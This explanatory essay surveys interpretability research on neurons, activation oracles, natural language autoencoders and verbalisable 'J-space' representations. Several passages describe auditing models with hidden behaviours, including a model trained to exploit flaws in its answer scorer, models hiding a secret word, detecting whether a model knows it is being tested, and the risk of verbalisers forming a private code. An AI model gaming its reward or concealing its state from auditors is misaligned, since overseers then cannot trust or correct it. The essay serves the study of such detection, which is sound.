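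The number of neurons an observer has to consider may also be a problem. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that they tested, and the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In each of the four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and largest models, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. At ten words per label, describing the neurons behind one token of the largest model would take nearly 2.9 million words. But most of those neurons may be irrelevant to any particular question, and inneratom-ai credit earlier work by the research lab Transluce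 with showing that circuits built from neurons can be small and faithful.

inneratom-ai also questions where some of the cleanness comes from. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. In two other models of this type, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. It had not yet run this test on Goodfire's model, where the router depends much less on which token it receives.

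In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer open models. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

### Testing whether a label is correct

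The audit could refute the claim that individual neurons are too complicated for any observer to describe. If most neurons in a large model have short descriptions that predict their behaviour, then the failures of 2023 came from limits of the tools. The audit can't show that no fundamental limit exists, because finding the smallest circuit and proving that a behaviour never occurs would remain difficult even after the neurons were described. The 2 to 4 per cent of poles not yet understood wouldn't prove such a limit either, since someone may explain them later.

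It therefore matters whether the labels are correct or only better than the old ones. An experimenter can compare two labels by choosing inputs for which they imply different responses. For neuron 4e:55, she could use plain V shapes, cats drawn with round faces and cars seen from the side. The label "V shape" implies a response only to the first, while "cats and cars" implies a response to the other two. She should write down these predictions before running the network to avoid favoring either label. If all three kinds of image produced a response, neither label would be complete.

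She should also check whether her labellers can recognise a real mixture. She could make artificial poles by adding together the activations of two poles chosen at random, and hide them among the real ones. Let f be the share of these mixtures that the labellers wrongly judge to have one main job, and s the true share of real poles that have one. If the labellers recognise every real single-job pole and treat natural mixtures like artificial ones, the share they report is s + (1 − s)f. For a reported share of 90 per cent, this gives

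s = (0.9 − f)/(1 − f).

If f is 10 per cent, s is about 89 per cent and the audit's result stands, but if f is 80 per cent, s is only 50 per cent. On 28 November, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test the 90 per cent claim.

A label that passes these checks could still describe something the network doesn't use. An experimenter can rule this out by replacing the neuron's activations with the ones the label predicts and seeing whether the network still works, as Tigges and colleagues did in their simulation test. Their result of 73 per cent means the descriptions captured most of what mattered to the model's average performance on strong activations, but the test doesn't show whether the missing 27 per cent was noise or a second function.

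## Language models as readers of activations

Goodfire's agents studied neurons by choosing inputs and looking at the responses. Researchers have also trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. Such a model can process all 5,120 numbers of a layer's vector at once, which no person can do. But its report has to be short enough for people to read, and people need a way to tell whether it describes the vector or is just a good guess.

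An early method was to write the activations out as text. In *Neurons to Words*, Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger (2025) ran pictures of simple shapes through a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They rounded each of the 1,568 first-layer activations to one of five levels, wrote each level as a letter, and trained a language model to list the shapes from the letters. The rounding cut the layer from 50,176 bits to at most about 3,640, but the letters still took up around 1,000 tokens. Newer systems insert the activation vector itself instead of converting it to text.

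### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model whose activations they want to read. They give the copy a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", with a placeholder token in front of it. After the copy's second layer, they add the activation vector v to the placeholder's own vector h, rescaled to the same length as h:

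h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|.

If h is (0, 5) and v is (30, 40), v is rescaled from length 50 to length 5, the length of h. This gives (3, 4), and adding h gives (3, 9). Rescaling lets the copy handle vectors from different layers, whose lengths may differ greatly. The copy's remaining layers process the placeholder together with the question, and the copy writes an answer.

To turn the copy into an oracle, they trained it on about a million examples with known answers:

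- *System prompts.* The model has received an instruction, for example to talk like a pirate, and the question is about how it behaves.
- *Classification.* The question asks for a yes or no about the text, such as whether a film review is positive.
- *Context.* The oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones the activations belong to. Any text can supply such examples, so nobody has to label them.

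The oracles were then tested on tasks that were not in their training data. In the game Taboo, for example, a finetuned model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle gets the finetuned model's activations from a prompt that doesn't contain the secret word, and has to name the word.

| Task | Oracle | Best earlier method using the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Name the secret word in Taboo | 21% | 4% |
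| Find a hidden instruction the model decoded from its prompt | 59% | 52% |
| Say what harmful advice a model was finetuned on | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |

The oracles also beat the earlier internal methods at identifying whether a model assumed its user was a man or a woman. On one of the three tasks about secrets, however, a method that needs no access to activations did better than the oracles. It has the model complete a user's message that begins with words such as "The secret is".

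Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and don't express uncertainty, since they weren't trained to do so. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of the free-text answers from one set of oracles were too generic to check.

### Reading or guessing

Suppose an oracle is given a model's vector from a restaurant review and outputs that the reviewer is angry. The model may have represented the anger, or the oracle may have recovered the phrases "cold soup" and "never again" and inferred the anger from them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls the second case text inversion. Text inversion is hard to rule out because a language model's vector almost surely identifies the whole prompt, and an oracle copied from the model can usually infer the same things from that prompt as the model can. As with usable information,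 the result depends on the decoder's own ability to compute.

One control is to ask about something that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people with six attributes each, such as a favourite food, and finetuned models on biographies of them. They gave a finetuned model only a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle for Maria's favourite food. The answer wasn't in the prompt, and it wasn't in the oracle's weights either, because the oracle was a copy of the original model, which hadn't been trained on the biographies.

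For the open models, the oracles were right about 14 per cent of the time, against about 5 per cent for untrained copies. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. This is good evidence that the oracles read something from the vectors, although they were usually wrong. Some of the errors may come from the finetuned models, which answered over 80 per cent of open questions about the people correctly but did hardly better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

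The wording of a question can also influence the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the two options reversed. If the oracle just picks whichever option comes last, its two answers will contradict each other.

None of these controls detects information that the oracle misses. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies finetuned oracles that have blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words. If an oracle reports no sign of deception in a model, an auditor should therefore try a probe as well.

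### Autoencoders with text in the middle

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do not use a question. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives a vector and writes a description of it in fewer than 500 tokens. A second copy, the reconstructor, must produce the original vector from the description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the method with sparse autoencoders and points out that ordinary English replaces their learned dictionary.

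The researchers first trained both copies on Claude-written summaries of the text leading up to each vector. After this, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. The verbaliser then wrote several descriptions of each vector, and training made the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. This second stage raised the variance explained to between 60 and 80 per cent for three Claude models.

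A description can score well without being true or even readable. Some early runs without the summaries produced garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The two copies could also have developed a private code within normal-looking English. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The score dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

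A verbaliser can also get a good score by quoting the prompt. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a version that receives the vectors of 12 successive tokens. This version's descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text explained 64 per cent of the variance, against about 80 per cent with the descriptions, so a score of 64 per cent is possible without any account of what the model was doing. The paper's other evaluations suggest that quoting is not a major problem at present.

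Many specific claims in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these claims against the text, but there is no similar record for checking claims about what the model believed.

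The researchers tested some of those claims by changing the model's activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description mentioned a rabbit as the coming rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", edited the rest of the description to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly. At least in those cases, the description had captured something the model used.

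In another test, AI agents audited a model trained to exploit a list of flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model had learned the list from documents about a fictitious Oxford study. Agents with a text autoencoder could discover this without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the verbaliser was a copy of the audited model, so its descriptions may have come from information about the study stored in its own weights rather than from the vector. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to find the problem, but it makes the result weaker evidence that language models can read activations.

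A verbaliser made from the original model would avoid this ambiguity. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that text autoencoders trained for one model also work on lightly finetuned versions of it, with little loss in explained variance.

### How much fits into a report

A 200-token report drawn from a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens carries at most 200 × 17.2 = 3,440 bits. That is about 4 per cent of the 81,920 bits in a vector of 5,120 activations, so no verbaliser could give every possible vector its own 200-token report.

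People take in information even more slowly, at about 10 bits a second according to an estimate by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister. At that rate, reading one vector would take 8,192 seconds, or 2.3 hours. Reading the 6,400 vectors that a 64-layer model computes for a 100-token prompt would take about 20 months without a break.

These figures greatly overstate what an observer needs to learn. Anyone who has the weights can compute every vector from the prompt, and a 100-token prompt carries at most 1,720 bits. A 200-token report could therefore identify the vector exactly by quoting the prompt. That report would be useless as an interpretation, so a report can contain enough bits to identify a vector without being informative.

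Most of the 16 bits per activation also record unnecessary detail. If the activations varied independently and followed bell curves, preserving a share F of their variance would take at least

½ log<sub>2</sub>(1/(1 − F))

bits each. For F = 0.75, this is 1 bit, which gives 5,120 bits for the whole vector, a sixteenth of the raw count. Real activations are correlated and should need fewer.

An observer with a specific question usually needs far fewer bits still. Someone who wants to know whether the model treats a conversation as a test needs only one bit, although the right bit may be hard to get.

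The figure for the report is also too high, because ordinary prose is predictable. Absorbing 3,440 bits at 10 bits a second would take almost six minutes, but most people can read 200 tokens of ordinary prose, about 150 words, in less than a minute.

The number of descriptions can be a bigger problem than their length. To look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 knew it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 tokens of each transcript, which could add up to nearly 25,000 tokens of reading. They had another language model grade the descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 by hand and agreed with the model on 97 per cent. People can delegate the reading this way, but then they have to check the grader as well as the verbaliser.

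### The part a model can put into words

A model may be able to express only part of its internal state. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for that part in Anthropic's Claude models. They took the idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that a small amount of information becomes available to many brain processes at once, including speech. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts planning a shopping trip, which people can describe, with adjusting their posture, which they mostly do without noticing.

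To find the part of the activations that a model can express, the researchers calculated how a small change in a layer's activations affects the model's final vectors at the same token and all later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to separate a general tendency to say a word from its role in one context. The average is a matrix J, and multiplying it by the output matrix W gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later.

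Since there are more tokens than activations, combinations of these directions could describe almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only combinations of a few directions, usually no more than 25, in positive amounts. They call the set of these combinations the J-space. The J-space part of a vector is the combination closest to it, and the rest of the vector lies outside the J-space.

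In the middle layers, about 25 directions were typically active, and they never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what random directions would. Specifying 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 152,000 takes about 350 bits, so a short report could list them all.

The number of separate ideas seems to be smaller than 25. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two within a single layer. When the list was 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 were present once the model had read the first few. Many directions were therefore together representing one category.

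The definition more or less guarantees that the J-space affects a model's output, but not that the model reasons with it. In one prompt, the researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the J-space, though not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider component with an ant component, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the replacement produced the answer that matched the new component 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

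The rest of the vector might have done the same job. To find out, they derived a direction for each unspoken step without using the J-space, then split it into a J-space part, which typically had 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. They exchanged each part separately on 90 prompts:

| Part exchanged | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

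The small part produced most of the effect, and the rest seems to have acted mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. The share of variance a report explains can therefore be a poor measure of how much of the model's reasoning it describes.

Much of the model's ordinary work doesn't depend on the J-space. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Suppressing the ten strongest directions at each token could reduce accuracy on two-step questions to near zero, but it barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice tests. The sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping.

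The boundary of the J-space is approximate. The researchers defined directions only for concepts that a single token can name, so some concepts that take several tokens may lie outside it only because of that definition. They also don't claim that all harmful planning passes through the J-space, since a model might carry out a well-practised behaviour automatically. An auditor who found nothing suspicious there would learn something about the model's deliberate reasoning but couldn't rule out harmful behaviour that the model carries out automatically.

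### Structures without a human name

Information missing from a model's J-space, such as line width, can still be easy for people to name. In one experiment, Claude broke lines of text at the right width without any number appearing in its J-space. A number appeared there only when a question required it.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, September 2026) considers the harder case in which people have no suitable concept for what a model represents. It uses the term "xeno-representations" for distinctions that a model represents and uses but that people cannot adequately relate to their own concepts. A better verbaliser would not help with these, because people would have no words for what it found.

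They first argue from cardinality, the size of infinite sets. Every subset of a layer's possible states defines a property, which the states in that subset have and the others lack. If a layer has infinitely many possible states, Georg Cantor's theorem implies that it has uncountably many subsets, too many for even an infinite list to include. Finite descriptions can all be listed, by length and then alphabetically, so some properties have no finite description.

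Almost every set of whole numbers also lacks a finite description, but mathematicians still understand the even numbers and the primes. Most of the sets that can't be described are arbitrary collections that nobody has a use for. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most properties of a layer are arbitrary in the same way, and that only experiments can show which properties a model uses.

The argument can't show that a real network has even one xeno-representation. Anything the network computes has a finite description, because the file with its weights is one. Real activations also have finite precision, so a layer has some finite number N of states and 2<sup>N</sup> properties, each of which could in principle be written out as a list of states. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the problem then becomes one of description length. That is the limit on short explanations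 discussed earlier, and it doesn't show that the distinctions a trained network uses take long to describe.

Their empirical programme doesn't depend on cardinality. They propose looking for structures that meet three conditions:

- Researchers can find the structure again across a defined range of inputs.
- Changing it has specific, repeatable effects on the model's computation or behaviour, which random changes of the same size do not have.
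- Attempts to describe its meaning give weak or inconsistent results, although the structure itself is stable.

They would test these effects on data that wasn't used to find the structure, because a search through enough structures will turn up some striking effects by chance. One of their examples, all hypothetical, is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and an exception that changes how a legal rule applies. "Violated expectation" roughly fits all three, but the model might be using a more exact distinction.

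The programme is useful even if no xeno-representation exists, since researchers who only search for concepts they already have tend to find those. An auditor could also monitor or suppress a harmful structure without knowing what it means. The third condition is the weakest, because an observer may fail to describe a structure that can be described, as seems to have happened with neuron 4e:55. The 20 to 40 per cent of variance that text autoencoders miss isn't evidence of nameless concepts, since the autoencoders' scores were still rising with the logarithm of training steps.

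People can also learn new concepts. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and English speakers can learn the difference from examples. An experimenter could try to teach people a candidate structure the same way, by showing them inputs that activate it and inputs that don't, then asking them to sort new ones. If they succeeded, they would have learned at least a working version of the concept, even if it had no name. If they failed after long practice while a simple probe on the model's activations succeeded, that would be some evidence that those people can't learn the distinction, although more practice or better examples might still help.
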